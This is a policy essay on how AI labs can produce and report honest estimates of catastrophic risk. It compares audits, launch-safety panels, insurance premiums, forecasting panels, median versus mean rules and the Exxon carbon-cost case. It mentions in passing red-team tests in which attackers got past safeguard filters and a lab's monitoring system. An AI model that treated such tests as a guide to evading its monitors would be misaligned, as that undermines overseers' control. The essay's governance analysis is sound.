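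Auditors will also assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). These assessments could reveal a lot about a model that breaks into other companies' computers. But filters that work as intended may still let 30% of attackers through, and these descriptions don't require the auditor to estimate how likely a catastrophe is.

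Illinois will make a similar check compulsory. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) explains that a new state law will require AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries from January 2028. Anthropic has also promised a roughly annual third-party review, which its policy says will focus on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

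A lab that fears lawsuits has good reason to prefer this kind of audit, because a clean report on its procedures is evidence of reasonable care. A new estimate of 5% would be higher than the lab's own and would sit in its files, and the hospitals' lawyers would ask why the lab ignored it.

Procedural checks are still worth doing. An outsider can do them to a common standard without settling any scientific dispute, and they can catch simple but very damaging failures, such as filters that nobody switched on. But readers may take "the lab followed its procedures" to mean "the risk is low".

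In early 2026 METR went further and made its own assessment of the risk from AI agents that companies use internally, with help from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that the companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it identifies. Because one group assessed all four companies in the same month, the results are also easier to compare than if each company had assessed itself.

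OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November and presented the agreements as fulfilling its promises under the accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks that claim is plausible and praises the choice of assessors. But he says the agreements fall short of a September pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give evaluators the access that employees have.

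### Two estimates of the same launch

The US government has long asked for a second opinion on the risk of launching spacecraft that carry plutonium to generate electricity, since a rare launch accident could scatter the plutonium. Under a 1977 presidential directive, the Department of Energy analysed the risk of each such mission, and a separate Interagency Nuclear Safety Review Panel evaluated that analysis and wrote its own report. The White House received both before deciding whether to allow the launch. The panel didn't recommend for or against launching, so it had no decision of its own to defend.

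The panel wasn't fully independent, because officials from NASA and the Department of Energy helped run it, along with officials from the Defense Department and, later, the Environmental Protection Agency. But it could call on experts from outside the mission, see the technical data and reanalyze the accident scenarios.

NASA planned to launch nuclear-powered probes on the space shuttle, so the Air Force sponsored a review of how often the shuttle might fail. In 1983 the reviewers, Weatherwax and Colglazier, used the record of earlier solid rockets to estimate that a booster would fail about once in 35 launches. NASA's managers preferred their own estimate of 1 in 100,000.

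The reviewers' estimate may have been too high, since the boosters failed only once in 135 flights, though NASA redesigned the faulty joint after the Challenger accident. It was still far closer than the managers' estimate. The reviewers' estimate was available more than two years before the accident, but it did no good because NASA didn't have to act on it or explain why it disagreed.

A second estimate also adds less reassurance if it shares a weakness with the first. An outsider who relies on the lab's own test results may add much less than her independence suggests, because errors in those results could affect both estimates. She would do better to run some of her own tests, ideally ones the lab can't see in advance. MINT Research describes a pilot in which, according to Google's researchers, the company "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts".

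In 2019 another presidential memorandum replaced the temporary spacecraft panels with a permanent board. The board judges the quality of each mission's safety analysis and identifies any significant gaps, which is closer to checking the reasoning than to making a second estimate. This takes less work, and it may be enough when engineers have decades of data on rockets and plutonium containers. AI labs don't have comparable data, so a second estimate would be more useful for them.

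### What an insurance premium reveals

An insurer has an unusually good reason to estimate risk accurately, because it loses money on claims if it charges too little and loses customers if it charges too much. To set a premium, it also has to put a number on the risk instead of just calling it "low".

Suppose an insurer agreed to cover all the damage from the hospital attack, $500 million, for $18 million a year. The premium has to pay for expected claims, staff, profit and the insurer's reserve capital. The insurer therefore probably puts the annual chance of an attack below 3.6%, since at that level expected claims alone would use up the premium. If the lab had told the public that the chance was 0.1%, readers could reasonably ask why the lab was paying so much.

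The premium is less informative if several insurers compete, because the lab will tend to buy from whichever one is most optimistic about the risk. An insurer might also charge a high price because it is unsure about the risk, and a reader can't tell from the premium alone how much of it reflects that uncertainty and how much reflects the estimated risk.

A more serious problem is that liability insurance covers only the part of the hospitals' losses that the lab legally owes. If the chance of an attack is 2% but a court would make the lab pay after only one attack in five, the insurer expects to pay $2 million a year while the hospitals expect to lose $10 million. The premium therefore depends on how well the lab could defend itself in court as well as on the risk of an attack, and a law that gave labs immunity would reduce it to almost nothing without making anyone safer.

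Insurance policies also cap payouts. An insurer that will pay at most $100 million has no reason to care whether an attack causes $500 million of damage or $50 billion. Even without a cap, a large enough disaster would bankrupt any insurer, and the insurer would lose no more in a larger one. Premiums are therefore least informative about the worst catastrophes, which are the main concern of labs' safety policies.

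The gap can be very large. In 1957 private insurers were willing to cover about $60 million per American nuclear reactor. A government study published that year estimated the property damage from the worst accident it considered at $7 billion, more than 100 times as much. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act, which added $500 million of government cover and capped the industry's liability for an accident at the total of $560 million. An outsider could learn almost nothing from the premiums about the risk of larger losses, because insurers had priced only the first $60 million.

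Government rescue distorts prices even when private insurers sell the policies. After the September 11 attacks, many American insurers stopped covering terrorism. A 2002 law made them offer it again but committed the government to pay most losses above a certain amount, without charging insurers in advance, so they could leave much of the worst case out of their prices. If AI labs and their insurers expect a similar rescue, premiums will be too low even if nobody has misjudged the danger.

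Insurers are therefore more useful for estimating frequent, moderate losses, such as those from an AI agent deleting a customer's files. They will soon have claims data on these losses, and what they learn about a lab's safeguards may help others estimate the larger risks.

### Forecasting panels, and who should write the scenarios

A panel of forecasters can estimate losses that no insurer would cover, and its members needn't have a stake in the lab. The usual difficulty is that nobody can score a forecast of a catastrophe. In 2021, Karger, Monrad, Mellers and Tetlock proposed one answer, *reciprocal scoring*, which rewards forecasters for predicting what another group of skilled forecasters will say about the same question. If the groups can't communicate, the truth is a natural target for both.

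This gives people a reason to work hard on a question that may never resolve, but it also rewards a mistake that everyone shares. A forecaster who notices a danger the others have missed will score better if she keeps quiet about it. The Forecasting Research Institute found that accuracy on short-run questions had almost no correlation with views about long-run catastrophe, so the panel's past record offers limited reassurance.

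Forecasters also know less than the lab does. The lab could fix this by showing them the confidential version of its risk report, and they could record their estimates before and after reading it. If their estimate fell from 5% to 2%, the lab's evidence would have persuaded people with no reason to favor the lab. A drop to only 4.9% would mean the evidence had barely persuaded them, and the lab couldn't attribute that to their not having seen the confidential report.

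Whoever makes the estimate, there is a good case for having someone else write the scenarios. An insurer that did both could leave out the disasters that are hardest to price, and a lab could leave out those that would delay a release. Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, partly separates the two jobs by giving all the insurers that trade there the same list of disaster scenarios and requiring them to estimate what each one would cost them. This keeps insurers from choosing only convenient disasters, but they still calculate their own losses and could underestimate them.

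Writing a scenario can also make it seem more likely. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. The average estimate was 0.14%. Other forecasters estimated the chance of both a suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland at 0.47%. The combination can't be more likely than a suspension alone, because it is only one of the ways a suspension could happen, but the invasion made the story easier to imagine.

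Somebody who has spent a month working out how criminals would attack a hospital may overestimate the chance of that attack and underestimate the chance of attacks she never thought of. A separate estimator can work from a short, plain description of each scenario, but needs to add an allowance for everything missing from the list. An outsider who estimated the risk from only the entries on Anthropic's February list of people using Claude without filters would have missed the 50,000 contractors too.

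## How can one estimate serve engineers, regulators and courts?

Even with an outside reviewer, people inside the lab have to write the estimate, act on it and describe it to others. The simplest way to avoid contradictory numbers is to produce one estimate, with its range and assumptions, and base every other statement on it. This works only if the people who use the estimate can't change it.

### Who may change the number?

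A lab could adopt the following six steps without waiting for a new law. Researchers have documented most of the failures these steps guard against, but there is less evidence that the steps work, and it comes from other fields.

| Step | Failure it guards against | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Estimators record their own figures before any discussion | The first or most senior speaker pulls everyone towards one number | Experiments on group judgement |
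| They record them before seeing the release schedule | They aim for the answer executives want | Indirect, from experiments on accountability and on forensic experts |
| A different person decides on release, under a rule written in advance | The estimate bends to fit the decision, or the limit does | Bank data show the failure; the remedy is a proposal |
| Lawyers may correct facts and disclosures but not the estimate, and the lab logs their changes | Findings get vaguer before anyone acts on them | Interviews about data breaches show the failure; the remedy is a proposal |
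| The lab keeps dissenting estimates, with replies | A warning disappears, then turns up in a lawsuit unanswered | A proposal based on how courts treat opinions |
| The lab scores related predictions that come due within months | Nobody notices that the estimators are overconfident | Works for short-run questions; may not carry over to catastrophes |

The case for having estimators work alone first is fairly strong. In a 2011 experiment by Jan Lorenz and colleagues, Swiss students answered the same factual questions several times. Those who saw other people's answers converged on similar figures and grew more confident, but the group got no more accurate. Discussion can still help when one person knows something the others don't, so the estimators should then talk and revise their figures, as in Murray and colleagues' method. The lab should keep the estimates from both rounds. If five people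 start at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4%, 0.8% and 3% and all finish at 0.3%, the executive should ask what changed the mind of the person who said 3%.

There is less direct evidence for hiding the release schedule from estimators. In 2006 the psychologist Itiel Dror and colleagues showed each of five fingerprint examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had declared a match years earlier, but described the pair as a notorious false match. Four of the five changed their conclusion. The sample was tiny, and examining fingerprints is very different from estimating AI risk. Everyone at a lab also knows roughly when the next model is due. The lab can still withhold the exact date and the revenue at stake until the estimators have recorded their first figures, and it can include some estimators who don't work on the launch.

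The executive who decides on release should be free to overrule the limit, but only by explaining why in writing and without changing the estimate. Otherwise a figure slightly over the limit will stop the launch, which creates pressure to lower the figure. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, report that Anthropic gave this kind of problem as a reason for rewriting its policy in February 2026. Under the old version, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could mean very costly safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare it. A plaintiff will probably ask for the written override first, which should discourage executives from overruling the limit casually.

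Lawyers can legitimately contribute to the estimate. A lawyer might notice that testers had measured a 30% failure rate on an older version of the safeguards, and the estimators could then decide whether that changes their number. She could also add any legally required disclosure. But she couldn't replace "about a third of attackers got through" with "some attackers got through", because that would remove part of the estimate. The log would contain the old wording, the new wording and the factual reason for the change. Her legal advice would go in a separate memo, which the lab has a better claim to keep privileged.

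Labs and reviewers already log some changes they make to reports after publication. Anthropic added a changelog to its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview three days after publishing it. One entry clarifies that testers had attacked only one key component of the monitoring system. METR (2026) published both the original and updated versions of its review of Anthropic's February report, with an appendix on the differences. Under its scaling policy, Anthropic discloses the existence of every redaction in a public Risk Report, but the policy has no similar rule for wording changes made before executives approve the report.

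Keeping dissenting estimates on record is more uncomfortable, because a plaintiff will quote the highest figure in the file. But the dissenter may well have put her figure in a chat message too, and a court would then see it without the lab's response. Under *Omnicare*, a company is much safer if senior people considered a contrary view and rejected it for a reason. The lab could identify estimators by letter to protect them from irritated colleagues, though a subpoena could still reveal their names.

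Anthropic has tried parts of this. Bowman and colleagues published Anthropic's *Pilot Risk Report* (2025) with an internal review by two named colleagues and an outside review by METR. According to the report, both groups of reviewers could read the redacted passages and comment on whether the redactions were appropriate. Under its current policy, the company sends internal feedback to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer with each Risk Report, and must share the unredacted report with at least 200 employees. Staff can also report violations of the policy anonymously. However, an employee who thinks an estimate of 0.4% should be 4% may have no violation to report, so she depends on the feedback process.

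### Median or mean?

Even fully candid estimators can produce several different numbers from the same beliefs. Suppose a lab asks a group to estimate the annual chance that its new model helps someone carry out a biological attack that kills more than 50 people. The group's median is 0.4%, and it gives a 10% chance that the true figure is below 0.08% and a 10% chance that it is above 2%.

A *lognormal distribution* fits these beliefs. In this distribution the logarithm of the risk follows a bell curve, so an error by a factor of five is as likely in one direction as in the other. Its spread, σ, is the logarithm of 5 divided by 1.28 (the distance from the middle of a bell curve to its 90th percentile), or about 1.26. The mean is then

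mean = median × e^(σ²/2) = 0.4% × 2.2 ≈ 0.88%

The lab has promised not to release a model if the annual risk is above 0.5%.

| Summary of the same distribution | Value | Against a 0.5% limit |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely value (the peak of the curve) | 0.08% | Passes |
| Median | 0.4% | Passes |
| Mean | 0.88% | Fails |
| 90th percentile | 2% | Fails |

Any of the first three could honestly be called "our best estimate". If the lab picks one after seeing the results, it can choose whether the model passes even though no one's beliefs about the risk have changed, and its records will contain a real calculation for whichever number it chose. So the rule has to be written as "the mean must be below 0.5%" or "the median must be below 0.5%" before the estimators start.

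For a decision about harm, the mean is usually the better choice. If 1,000 labs were in this position with well-calibrated beliefs, about nine would see an attack within the year, not four, because the possibility of a 2% risk raises the expected number of attacks more than the possibility of a 0.08% risk lowers it. The Hand formula also depends on expected losses, so a plaintiff's expert would multiply the damage by 0.88%. A lab that used 0.4% would undervalue every precaution by more than half.

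The median has its own defenders, because it depends less on guesses about extreme cases. With the same median of 0.4%, the mean varies greatly with the width of the range:

| 10th to 90th percentile | Mean | Against a 0.5% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% to 0.8% | 0.46% | Passes |
| 0.08% to 2% | 0.88% | Fails |
| 0.04% to 4% | 2.0% | Fails |

If approval depends on the mean risk estimate, uncertainty counts against the lab, so it can get its model approved by learning more about the risk or by claiming to know more than it does. Using the median removes both incentives because uncertainty no longer counts against the lab. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) instead sets risk tiers in advance and adds a safety margin that depends on the uncertainty. The lab also needs to fix the rule for the margin in advance, so that it can't adjust the margin to get its model approved.

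The choice matters even when the ratings are words, as with the "low" for misalignment in Anthropic's August 2026 report. As *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains, Anthropic defined this risk as *expected* harm, which is a mean, so greater uncertainty alone could justify raising the rating from "very low". But according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic also described the higher rating as caution, which suggests a safety margin on top of the estimate. With an explicit rule, readers would have known whether the rating included such a margin.

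### Scoring what comes due soon

A lab can check whether its estimators are overconfident by having them predict things it will soon be able to verify. They might predict what share of outside testers will get past the safeguards by June, or how many days engineers will need to fix the next serious weakness. The forecasts of future risk tiers that the EU's Code requires could also be used for this check. Someone outside the team should choose the questions.

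If the estimators give a 10th-to-90th percentile range for each of 20 such quantities and are well calibrated, about 16 of the ranges should contain the right answer. If only ten do, the estimators are almost certainly overconfident, because a well-calibrated group with independent errors would do that badly only about 0.3% of the time. The lab should then hesitate to accept a narrow range for the biological attack. If the range should have been 0.04% to 4%, the mean would be 2.0%, more than twice the group's figure.

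A good score proves much less, because people who predict test results well may have no special insight into whether terrorists will try to make a weapon. Scoring checks the parts of the estimate about safeguards and capabilities, and whether forecasters tend to give ranges that are too narrow.

Anthropic's policy requires each Risk Report to discuss changes in the company's safeguards and any safety goals it missed, but doesn't require the report to score the company's earlier probabilities. In the policy's update log, Anthropic (2026) says that some of its early tests weren't designed to provide the safety buffer that the first version called for. The company said in 2024 that its methods couldn't give confident predictions of this kind, so it had relied on rough ones, and that numerical predictions might become necessary later. Rough predictions are still worth writing down because a lab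 could score them to find out how accurate they were.

### Three sentences that agree

Once the lab has fixed its rule, it can write for different readers without changing the estimate. Under the mean rule, it might write:

| Reader | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Executive deciding on release | The mean estimate is 0.88% a year, above our 0.5% limit, so we will not release the model until stronger safeguards bring the mean below the limit. |
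| Regulator | With current safeguards, we estimate a mean annual risk of 0.88% (median 0.4%, 10th to 90th percentile 0.08% to 2%), which exceeds our 0.5% limit, so we have postponed release. |
| Investor | We have postponed our next model because our estimate of its risk of contributing to a mass-casualty attack exceeds our limit, and we will lose revenue if we cannot reduce that risk. |

The investor's sentence leaves out the probability, but all three statements are consistent. It says that the estimate "exceeds" the limit because this has already happened, and "could exceed" would present it as only a possibility.

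Engineers need the breakdown behind the risk estimate. If the risk is proportional to the share of attackers who get past the safeguards, halving that share would reduce the mean to 0.44%, and the model would pass. A cut of about 43% would be just enough. This gives the engineers a target they can test and the executive a way to launch the model without arguing with the estimators.

If the lab had instead adopted a rule based on the median, it could have released the model and described the risk as 0.4%. That would be defensible if all three readers also saw the mean, but much harder to defend if the release file contained only the median and the regulator later found the mean calculated in an email.

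### Exxon's two carbon costs

A company can legally use two numbers for what sounds like the same thing, as Exxon Mobil showed in a New York court in 2019. The state had sued the company under the Martin Act, New York's securities fraud law, over how it accounted for future climate rules. The judge's decision, *People v Exxon Mobil Corp* (Ostrager, 2019), describes the two figures in detail.

Exxon's public figure was a "proxy cost" of carbon, which it used to forecast world demand for oil and gas. The figure represented every policy that governments might adopt, such as carbon taxes, emissions standards and support for renewable energy. In developed countries it reached about $60 per ton of emissions in 2030 and $80 in 2040. A higher proxy cost meant lower expected demand, which affected the oil and gas prices Exxon assumed when evaluating new projects.

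The other figure, a "greenhouse gas cost", was what a particular project might have to pay for its own emissions. A separate team put default values in an internal guide for about 150 business units and told planners to replace them if they had better local information. These costs were generally lower than the proxy cost because they covered only some of the policies. In Alberta, for example, the law taxed only part of a project's emissions, so planners there used the actual tax for some years.

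The New York Attorney General's *Pre Trial Brief* alleged that from 2010 to 2016 the internal guide told employees to apply costs far below those Exxon described publicly. Osler's *Exxon wins first climate change disclosure securities fraud case* lists two further claims, that Exxon applied no proxy cost to projects in developing countries and that parts of its business elsewhere applied too low a cost or none. According to PBS's *Exxon Mobil wins lawsuit over climate change risks*, the state argued that this made some projects look more attractive than they were.

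The state lost after a 12-day trial. It had dropped the two claims that required proof of intent, so it only needed to show that Exxon had misled investors about something material. Ostrager found that it had not, for several reasons:

- The two costs measured different things, and Exxon's publications distinguished between them.
- No reasonable investor in 2013 to 2016 would have relied on speculative costs 20 or more years away, for projects that Exxon hadn't identified.
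- No investor testified to having been misled. The one market analyst whose testimony the state presented had read Exxon's main reports about a year late and didn't recall learning anything new.
- When the state's expert put the higher proxy cost into 27 internal models, the projects still earned an average return of 12.7%.

The first reason would help a lab only if its numbers measured different things, as a median of 0.4% and a mean of 0.88% do when the lab labels them. It would not help a lab that estimated the risk of the same attack in the same year at 2% for the release decision and 6% for the prospectus. The reasons about materiality would help a lab less than they helped Exxon, because a biological attack could happen next year and postponing a model affects revenue immediately. The decision also came from one trial judge, so other courts don't have to follow it.

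Exxon won, but only after three and a half years of investigation and pre-trial discovery, during which it handed over millions of pages and the state made scores of its internal models public. Careless labels caused some of the trouble. The state attached great significance to documents in which employees had written "GHG proxy costs", combining the two names. Ostrager thought this unsurprising because Exxon deliberately kept the teams apart. A lab that separates its estimators from its other staff, as the procedure above recommends, will need a shared list of definitions to avoid the same confusion.

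Exxon partly aligned the two figures in June 2014, less than three months after publishing the reports at issue in the case. The state presented this as evidence that the reports had been misleading. Exxon's witnesses replied that they expected developed countries to adopt a carbon price by 2030, which would make the two figures the same. The evidence also showed that the company had been considering the change for at least four years. A lab that corrects a discrepancy should record its reason at the time, or the correction may look like an admission.

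### Separate documents, same executives

Anthropic separates its voluntary policy from its legal compliance. In December 2025 it published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet SB 53 and other legal requirements, and said its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain a voluntary statement of what it considers best practice.

The two documents cover different risks. The compliance framework includes cyberattacks and radiological and nuclear weapons, while Williams and Freund note that the February 2026 rewrite of the voluntary policy removed radiological and nuclear risks and references to cyber operations. If the hospital attack were large enough to meet SB 53's definition, it would belong in the compliance framework but not among the voluntary policy's main threats. A reader could easily take the attack's absence from a Risk Report to mean that Anthropic considered it unlikely.

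Keeping the documents apart has advantages. Under SB 53, developers can face financial penalties for breaking the commitments in their frameworks, as Anthropic noted when it endorsed the bill. A company that had to put all its ambitions in that framework would have a reason to promise less. Anthropic can also change its voluntary policy as it learns, and it revised the February version four times by July.

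But the separation covers definitions and promises, not facts. Both documents depend on the same tests and safeguards, and a plaintiff can demand the records behind both. SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk extends beyond the compliance framework, so calling a Risk Report voluntary doesn't exempt it. In the February report, Anthropic says the document "may serve some regulatory requirements".

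METR's example framework instead combines the requirements of the EU Code and SB 53 in one document and marks which passages come from each. This makes contradictions easier to find. METR offers the framework as a template and doesn't claim that it would reduce risk to an acceptable level. A lab that prefers two documents could get much of the same benefit by attaching the same page of estimates, with definitions and dates, to both.

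Neither arrangement assigns different people to approve the risk assessment and to decide on release. Under Anthropic's policy, staff experts draft the Risk Report, but the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide both whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead with the model. Two people who want to release a model therefore have the final say on a report that might contain reasons not to. Executives do need some way to reject careless work, but they could return a draft with written objections while the experts' original figures stayed in the file.

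The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally receive the report and the internal feedback only after the executives have approved the report. Williams and Freund suggest requiring the board's approval before the company deploys models above a certain level of capability. That would let the board stop a release, but it would need to see the experts' first estimates as well as the version the executives accepted.
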